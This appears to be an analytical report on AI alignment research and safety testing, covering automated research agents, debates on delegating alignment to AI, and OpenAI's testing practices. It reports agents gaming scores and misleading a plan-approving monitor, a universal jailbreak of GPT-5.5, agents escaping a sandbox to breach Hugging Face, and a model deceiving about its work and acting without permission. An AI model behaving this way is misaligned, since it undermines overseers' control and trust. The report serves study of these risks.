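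Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. Chen and colleagues found similar results in 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal and 30 that did not. This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting points helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for jailbreaks, the agents started with a wider range of methods but converged again within about 20 attempts. The agents in the August experiment also had a survey of the literature, so even those without a human proposal could draw on plenty of published human ideas.

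### What the capability check can miss

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the evaluator tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, with 200 or 300 questions for each. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score was entirely below the untrained model's.

This rule misses substantial losses. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 75%, for example, the margin of error is:

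1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 6 points

Two intervals of this width stop overlapping only when the scores are about 12 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and write that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged. Anthropic nevertheless states in its summary that the agents improved the models "without degrading capabilities."

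The detailed results suggest a real loss in the ability to follow instructions. The reported method lowered the score on that test for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any single drop could be noise, but if the changes were random and independent, the chance of ten drops would be only 1 in 1,024. The changes are not fully independent, because some failures share an untrained model, but noise is still an unlikely explanation for all ten drops.

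The check treats the lack of a clear difference as a match, a mistake that a non-inferiority test avoids. To rule out a loss of more than 3 points, a developer would need about 1,600 questions even if the two models scored exactly the same, eight times as many as in the mathematics and instruction tests. Testing every method this way would slow the search, but the developer could test only the winning method.

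A check on refusals had a similar weakness in two longer runs, one on a model with 32 billion parameters and one on a model with 72 billion. In each week-long run, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. This time, the agents optimised the Petri score itself, and they soon found that a model could score better by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

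The check kept out the worst cases, but the winning method it accepted only just passed. Its average rating for excessive refusal was 1.047 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, and the lower end of its confidence interval fell exactly on the limit. That difference is tiny, but a search over hundreds of methods will tend to find ones that barely pass.

### Who caught the cheating

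After each run, Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and looked for cheating. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

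The rate is low, but it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. If the monitor missed half, the true rate would be nearly 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scoring.

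Even without the cheats, luck still inflates the winning score, because picking the best of 150 honest methods benefits from the same noise as resubmitting one method. A fresh test of the winner corrects for both.

### Repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In the test closest to how a company might use these agents, Chen and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial training with alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agents worked on all ten failures together and could change only the training data, not the training method.

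In about 60 hours, the agents tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and reached a Petri score of 65%, where higher is better. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full production alignment training, reached 72%. If we read the score as the share of the safety gap closed, the agents' best solution left 35% of the gap open, a quarter more than the 28% left by the full procedure.

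The true difference may be larger, because the agents used Petri to choose between solutions, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 results. Petri was therefore no longer a held-out test. The full procedure also has to address many problems besides these ten. A fairer comparison would test both models with a new audit that also covers other failures.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's claim that the agents' solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. That procedure has a much wider purpose, and the agents' model had already learned from some alignment data before the agents started. Still, reaching 65% with 2,400 examples is notable, and a developer could use such a method for an early repair even if it cannot replace the full training.

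### A narrower title

The August study's original title, used in the version on Anthropic's research blog, was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). The current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which limits the claim to failures that researchers can already define and measure. The new title better fits the conclusion in both versions' summaries, which is only that automating research on well-characterized failures may soon be practical.

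Other wording changes also narrow the claims. The blog version says in its results that the reported methods preserve general capability, while the current version has "largely preserves". The current summary calls the researchers' proposals "one-shot" methods, which makes clear that the researchers had no chance to improve them. The blog version also contrasts an "objective benchmark" with a fallible human, while the current version refers to evaluations specified in advance. The new wording is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and language models do some of the grading.

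Both versions have the same main findings, including the 39 flagged methods and the comparison of 65% with 72%. The appendix of the blog version already included the warning that the capability check misses drops of up to 11 to 13 points. The revision therefore brings the claims closer to the same evidence.

### Average, worst case and confidence

The April experiment supports a claim about average performance on two tasks, chat preferences and mathematics, where the agents' method did far better than two researchers had done in a week. The method's advantage was smaller on code, and for production training Anthropic has reported only the inconclusive test of another method. Nobody knows how well the two researchers would have done with the 800 hours and unlimited submissions the agents had.

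The August experiment is evidence that agents can reduce known failures in small models on average. It does not show that they match a human team working normally, because the human researchers had only one attempt. Only the Opus 4.8 test compares the agents with a developer's full procedure, and the agents were seven points behind it. They would therefore fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin unless the scores are very noisy.

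Neither experiment supports a claim about the worst case. The instructions for Petri's auditor specified which failure to look for but did not describe the repair, so the auditor could not target the repair's particular weaknesses as an adaptive tester would. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training, which undid some of the late safeguards described earlier.

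The evidence is mixed on whether this faster research can provide equal confidence. The agents had to describe each method before they saw its results, and Anthropic published the code for both experiments, so other people can check the work. Wen and colleagues found that they could understand the agents' ideas in much less time than they would have needed to propose them. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results. Mistakes are also harder to notice in research that has no clear score.

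In August, however, Claude models did the research, approved the plans, looked for cheating, and ran and judged the audits. A blind spot they share could affect every stage. People could partly check for such a blind spot by reading a random sample of the records the monitor did not flag, provided they can recognise cheating.

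## Letting AI systems assess the safety of their successors

In Anthropic's experiments, people chose which failures to repair and decided what the results meant. A more ambitious proposal is to give that work to AI agents as well. Each generation of agents would do the research and gather the evidence that the next generation is safe, and people would do less each time. Under the full method, human researchers would gather and weigh the evidence for every new model themselves.

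OpenAI adopted a version of the proposal in 2023, when it set up a team to solve alignment within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as people, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, discussed the plan in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023). The team later collapsed, but according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to leave safety work to AI once AI systems can improve themselves.

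### The plan and the case for it

The most detailed critique of the plan comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe it roughly as follows, where N is the current generation of agents:

1. Researchers confirm that the earliest agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
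2. Many copies of generation N work with human researchers on ways to align generation N + 1.
3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that generation N + 1 is not scheming. A safety case is one form this can take.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys generation N + 1, which then helps to assess generation N + 2.
5. People delegate more of the research in each round, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

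The hope is that each AI system can assess its successor because the successor is only slightly more capable. But small risks add up over many rounds. If each round has an independent 1% chance of approving a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. After the first mistake, a scheming agent would help write the next assessment.

The main argument for the plan is speed. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), expects AI agents to accelerate the research that makes AI more capable. If safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, it will fall behind unless developers hold back. He therefore wants to build AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is no harder, and probably much easier, than building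 a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. People could still supervise the research by reviewing it as it appears and stepping in only when they see a problem.

Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes a similar view in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He thinks people will be able to read and understand the work of an AI researcher as capable as they are, and that developers can gradually improve their safeguards as the agents improve. He is encouraged by progress in 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in automated audits than Opus 4 had six months earlier. Claude had also taken over almost all the coding for his team's research.

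These audits, like Petri, already depend on AI systems to assess other AI systems. Leike calls them very imperfect, but the best measure available. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a limited assistant role is very little evidence of how more capable models will behave when working independently. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned, but finds the improvement too small given the higher stakes.

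### How honest research could give a false assessment

Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents' research may look convincing but contain errors nobody has noticed. They set aside the possibility that the agents sabotage it.

Alignment is hard to measure because a developer can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the new agent. Capabilities are easier to measure because a benchmark usually tests something close to what the developer wants.

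The next step in the argument is that people are bad at this kind of judgment. Some tasks are easy to check without precise criteria: most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define one exactly. Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise if it has no clear criteria and human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Chen and colleagues avoided such tasks by choosing failures that existing benchmarks could score.

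Bowkis and colleagues support this step with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. The example shows that experts can share a mistake for a long time, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers do. It also shows that the full method can fail even when no AI is involved.

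Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research will be harder to find than errors in human research. One is that developers train agents to win human approval, which mostly removes the errors people notice. Suppose that 100 papers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find ten errors and miss ten. If training then eliminates nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, the reviewers will find about two errors and miss about eight. The number of missed errors has fallen only a little, but reviewers who judge the research by the errors they find will think it has improved a great deal. The outcome is worse if training also teaches the agent to make new kinds of convincing errors.

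AI agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. They can also produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry and nobody can trace how the papers depend on one another. Finally, the solution for making a superintelligence safe may use concepts that people can't understand.

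There is good evidence that agents make errors, but less evidence that the errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas a reviewer of new research does not know in advance whether a task can be done.

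The last step in the argument is that developers cannot rely on trial and error to fix the problem. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. But an error in a safety assessment may surface only after the developer has deployed a misaligned agent, when it could be too late. Carlsmith similarly contrasts a failed training run, which wastes time and money, with a flawed safety case, which developers might not get a second chance to correct.

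This is less true of the early generations. A developer who discovers that they misjudged a weak agent can withdraw it and learn from the mistake, as long as the agent hasn't done serious harm. But it is hard to know whether the lesson still applies to an agent more capable than the people studying it.

### Ten checks with one shared flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when each piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher if they all rely on the same theory of how agents behave and that theory is wrong.

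We can put numbers on a similar case. Suppose that ten checks each miss a fault 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten checks miss the fault is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

That is about six in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten checks share a flaw that makes every one of them miss the fault. The chance that they all miss it becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

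This is 5%, about 8,500 times as high. Adding more checks with the same flaw barely helps. The chance of missing the fault is 7.6% with three checks and 5% with either ten or a thousand. One additional check without the flaw would reduce the chance to 1.5%, even if that check also misses 30% of faults.

The effect on a developer's decision can be large. Suppose a safe agent always passes, and before any checks the developer puts the chance that the new agent is scheming at 10%. After ten passes, a developer who assumes the checks are independent will put that chance at less than one in a million, while one who accounts for the possible shared flaw will put it at about one in 180.

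Testing each check separately would hardly reveal the shared flaw, because it raises each check's miss rate only from 30% to 33.5%. Being more sceptical of every AI-written paper may not be enough either. A cautious developer might assume that each check misses half of all faults, but if they still treated the checks as independent, they would expect ten checks to all miss a fault only about once in 1,000 cases, so they also have to discount the body of evidence as a whole.

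The 5% is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs showed that people's errors can be correlated too. With AI agents, the correlation can also change suddenly. Suppose the arguments in many papers depend on an agent being unable to manipulate its own training. If the next generation learns to do so, all of those arguments fail together.

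Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety cases that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This would help with known dependencies, such as two papers that use the same technique, but the map cannot include a shared assumption that nobody has recognised.

### Which research people can check

Carlsmith replies that much alignment research is easier to judge than this argument implies. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. The first aims to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters users. The second resembles ordinary science, in which researchers interpret experiments, test predictions or check mathematics. The third is conceptual research, which resembles philosophy. Experiments and proofs can't settle most of its questions, so people have to rely on thinking about them.

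Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, because scientists have a good record of evaluating such work. AI agents could do a huge amount of this research, including work on how to supervise AI and detect scheming. The results would help people automate conceptual research, which he agrees may be much harder to evaluate.

He also points out that people can examine how research was produced as well as the research itself. For example, researchers could train an agent on physics problems they can grade, then test it on harder ones they can also grade. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will do well on problems too hard for them to grade. The inference fails if the agent is scheming, because it could behave well only on the problems people can check.

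Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree partly about where the difficult judgments occur. Carlsmith sees interpreting an experiment as part of ordinary science and thinks people do it fairly well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a routine experiment involves choices about what to look for and how to report it, and that someone still has to decide what the results imply about a more capable agent. Both could be right, because people may be able to verify that an honesty test was run correctly and still misjudge what it shows about the next generation.

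In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that researchers can now measure progress in many areas, for example with the "performance gap recovered" metric and automated audits. In other areas, they could write a scoring guide and refine it until it is hard to cheat. Agents could also replicate the most interesting findings many times. Replication protects against lucky results, but it won't expose a shared flaw if the same model repeats the experiment with the same assumptions.

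Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, even though its research focused on supervising AI on such tasks for much of 2025. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for these tasks, and both have unsolved problems. A developer could train an agent on a similar task that is easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, but the agent would learn only what those tests measure. Or people could break the task into smaller questions, perhaps with two agents debating the answers. They would still have to combine the answers, which brings back the problem of shared flaws.

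Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work differently. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments, while conceptual research involves working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although the same researchers often do both conceptual and empirical research.

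This matters for deciding what to automate first. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical alignment research to become automated anyway, because it needs much the same skills as capabilities research. He therefore sees more value in work that complements it, especially deciding what to measure. Agents optimising poor measures could produce a less aligned system than developers would get by following their best guess about how to train it. Direct work might produce a safe system, but he thinks it would be hard to be very confident that it had without better conceptual research. Developers would then face the same uncertainty about the safety of each new generation.

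### Three automated runs that were difficult to judge

Case studies from one alignment research team show that automated research is already hard to judge. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed to raise a score and could produce a couple of hundred jargon-filled submissions. The team also paused individual agents to ask about their goals.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model artificial concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky score. This cheating didn't spoil the overall result, but the researcher had missed it despite knowing the task well.

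In the second run, which went best, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. This is some evidence against the worry that agents will choose poor measures, although the researchers still had to check that the result was correct.

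The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post claiming that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. Language models graded the drafts. The agents soon found that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they resubmitted it repeatedly instead of improving it, and continued after the researchers told them to try something new. The task may have encouraged this, because the agents were originally told to maximise the score and the conclusion was fixed in advance. When the team repeated the run, the researcher dismissed it entirely and overlooked some useful work.

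The repeat also supports the concern about shared flaws. Although the team had switched to another Claude model, the agents in both runs separately settled on the same unusual evidence, the share of changes to a testing program that were written by Claude. A developer who counted these as two independent findings would be overconfident. But these were only a few runs by one team, and both models came from the same company.

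### What evidence would decide the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from research with known errors. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty research or a faulty model to see whether they notice the flaws without being told about them. If they miss simple flaws, they will probably miss complicated ones. Passing the test would be less informative, because real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The proposal's author now thinks that the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar one might.

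Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team uses agents to help look for them. To test their argument fully, the experiment would also need papers written by people. It should record which errors each reviewer missed, not only how many. If 60 errors were planted and the reviewers together found them all, the rule of three would put the chance of such an error escaping every reviewer below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

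Researchers could use completed research projects to test agents on errors that nobody planted. They could give an agent the early notes from a project that finished after the agent's training data ends, then compare its conclusions with what the project found. They could also have agents forecast events that tend to occur together, to test whether they combine related pieces of evidence correctly.

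Bowkis and colleagues' comparison with human research would be much less convincing if reviewers caught errors in the agents' papers as often as in human papers, and models from different companies rarely missed the same errors. If reviewers instead caught fewer errors with each new generation, even as the papers looked better, the case for handing over the research would be much weaker.

No such experiment can directly test people's ability to judge agents more capable than they are. Bowkis and colleagues propose a substitute in which non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can grade. A good result would support using agents at about the level of human experts, which is where Leike and Carlsmith want to start. It would be weaker evidence for using later generations, because the gap between people and those agents could be much larger than that between non-experts and experts.

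## Shortened safety testing before AI models are released

A developer has to decide how long to test a model before releasing it. Full testing means spending months on the version customers will get, with tests designed for that model. A developer can save time by automating the tests, running them on an unfinished version or relying on results from an older model. OpenAI reportedly did all of these in 2025. It has slowed down again since July 2026, so we can examine what it found with the extra time and effort.

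### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought OpenAI should have become more cautious as its models improved.

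Skipping certain tests may matter more than shortening the testing period. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These can involve fine-tuning a model on custom data to find out what a determined person could make it do. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. The older result provides little reassurance about them. If the older model can do the task, a more capable one probably can too, and the old test doesn't show what else the newer model can do.

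OpenAI also tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and then kept changing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company could check that claim with fairly little work by deciding how large a difference would matter and then repeating a sample of the tests on the final version.

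OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This could be true, because the length of a test is only a rough guide to what it can find. Suppose that each day of testing has a 5% chance of exposing a certain flaw. The chance of finding it in n days is:

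1 − 0.95ⁿ

Five days of testing give a 23% chance of detecting the flaw, and six months of working days give 99.9%. If automation lets the testers do four days' work in one, five days cover 20 days' work, and the chance rises to 64%. To match six months of testing in five days, automation would have to make testing 26 times as fast. But if none of the tests can detect the flaw, the chance is zero no matter how long they run.

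Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a revised version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for testing for and guarding against severe risks. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shorter tests, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new framework. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. Outsiders therefore have to trust those leaders to follow the rules, and employees may not be able to check either. A former employee told Obsolete that, even while working at OpenAI, they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

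### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

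The combined model did well on most automated tests, including tests of its behaviour. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy.

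OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour to change its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

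A longer test of the same kind probably would not have helped. OpenAI blames gaps in its tests and does not mention a lack of time. Additional trial users would probably have enjoyed the flattery too, making OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Extra time would have been useful if someone had used it to investigate what the expert testers had noticed. Their unease was justified in this case, but we would need to know how often they feel uneasy about harmless updates before deciding how much weight to give it.

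OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and hallucination (invented facts) as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was an expert's judgment. Until then, it had used its tests for those problems mostly to track progress.

### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards nobody outside could check

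In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking skills and safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested those safeguards before the release and found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps.

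OpenAI then updated the safeguards. AISI could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI responded that its own tests with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks.

That is some evidence, but a new attack by AISI would have been better, because OpenAI had already repaired the safeguards against AISI's first jailbreak, which was therefore no longer a held-out test. A new attack need not have taken long, since six hours had been enough to break the earlier version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concedes that the new safeguards may be robust and that OpenAI can also ban suspicious accounts. It objects that the public has only OpenAI's word that the safeguards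 are robust, and that a company can ignore outside testers even when they find a problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It also took anonymised conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. This method is quick and closer to real use than invented prompts, but it cannot show how the conversation would have gone if GPT-5.5 had written the earlier answers too.

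OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's test results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation for each answer. It tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could affect the risk. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not confident that OpenAI's tests would detect new alignment problems or dangerous capabilities. He still thought the model was probably far enough from being dangerous, mainly because of his overall impression and other people's reactions.

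Other outside testers have too little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. SecureBio had four days to assess Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and had to narrow its assessment.

### Pauses in training after July 2026

A review just before release comes too late if a model can do damage inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken an unreleased model offline after it misbehaved while employees were using it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for stopping and for publishing the details, but warned that patching incidents one at a time would not fix the underlying problem.

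The same month, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was running them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening security and monitoring in its research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs and gathered more evidence of alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said the affected work would wait "as long as it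 takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

These measures were soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Its other assumption, that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, was correct in this case. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

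The response was much slower than the detection. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

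The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its own models had found further weaknesses when it used them to attack the training environment.

### A safety case before training, and a review at each stage

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case. The proposal partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' objection that safety arguments for AI mostly start once the model exists.

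Under the guidelines, developers should review training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, attack their own sandboxes and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set a level of recognition that would block further training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

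OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. This caution is justified, because most of the paper's guidelines describe good practice, and a developer could follow all of them without showing that the model is safe enough. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thinks adopting them all would be a large improvement but would still not make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

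The September incident shows one advantage of writing the safety argument down. OpenAI had stated that its safety case depended on the model having no internet access, so when the agent reached the internet, the company knew which part of its argument had failed. High test scores alone would not have made that clear.

By 18 November, OpenAI had described a wider system with three stages. Researchers train and test a model in a sandbox, then employees use it for practical work, and then the company releases it. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model, because each stage gives the model more access. In the sandbox, isolation and monitoring provide most of the protection. At the second stage, employees may give the model access to the internet, company code and internal messages, so its alignment matters more.

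OpenAI has also built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order, according to 凤凰网. This addresses the failed automatic stop in September, although a person or system still has to give the order.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but give the company more confidence. It adds that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, though this wording leaves open how often either will do so.

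### Whether the slower process caught more

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Saachi Jain, who now leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Both remarks appear in thezvi. OpenAI still plans to train later models from the same base.

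Under the process OpenAI used until the GPT-4o episode, this model might have reached the public, because a poor result on deception did not usually block a launch. But how OpenAI used the result may matter more than how long it tested. In May 2025, more than a year before the pauses, the company had promised to treat deception as a reason to block releases. A fast test might have been enough if a poor result could also have stopped the launch.

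The table compares four problems by how OpenAI discovered them.

| Problem | How OpenAI discovered it | How far the model had got |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o, April 2025 | User feedback and monitoring over about two days | Public release |
| Misbehaviour of an unreleased model, disclosed in July 2026 | Use by employees | Internal use |
| Internet access, September 2026 | Automatic monitoring within 15 minutes | Training |
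| Deception and exceeding permission in GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests | Before release |

In all three cases from 2026, OpenAI found the problem before the model reached the public. This is encouraging, but the table includes only problems that someone noticed and OpenAI disclosed, so a process that missed many others could produce the same table.

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident, so the company already knew what kind of behaviour to catch. The September breach is better evidence because it was new. The monitoring was fast that time, but Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying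 its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

Outsiders could judge the value of slower testing much better if developers recorded when and how they found each serious problem. If nearly all the problems appeared in the first few days, a short test would miss few of them. If many appeared only after several weeks, or only once employees had used the model, a developer who skipped that testing would probably release a model with some of those problems. Developers would also have to report the problems that users found later, since otherwise a developer who tested less could appear to have been thorough.

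Some of this information may come from four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can see material such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. This is much more than the few days of access SecureBio had, but OpenAI still decides who gets access.

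Outside assessors have an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it has this incentive because it works with unreleased models and gets free use of AI products, although it takes no other payment from the companies.

### When staff opinion replaces a test

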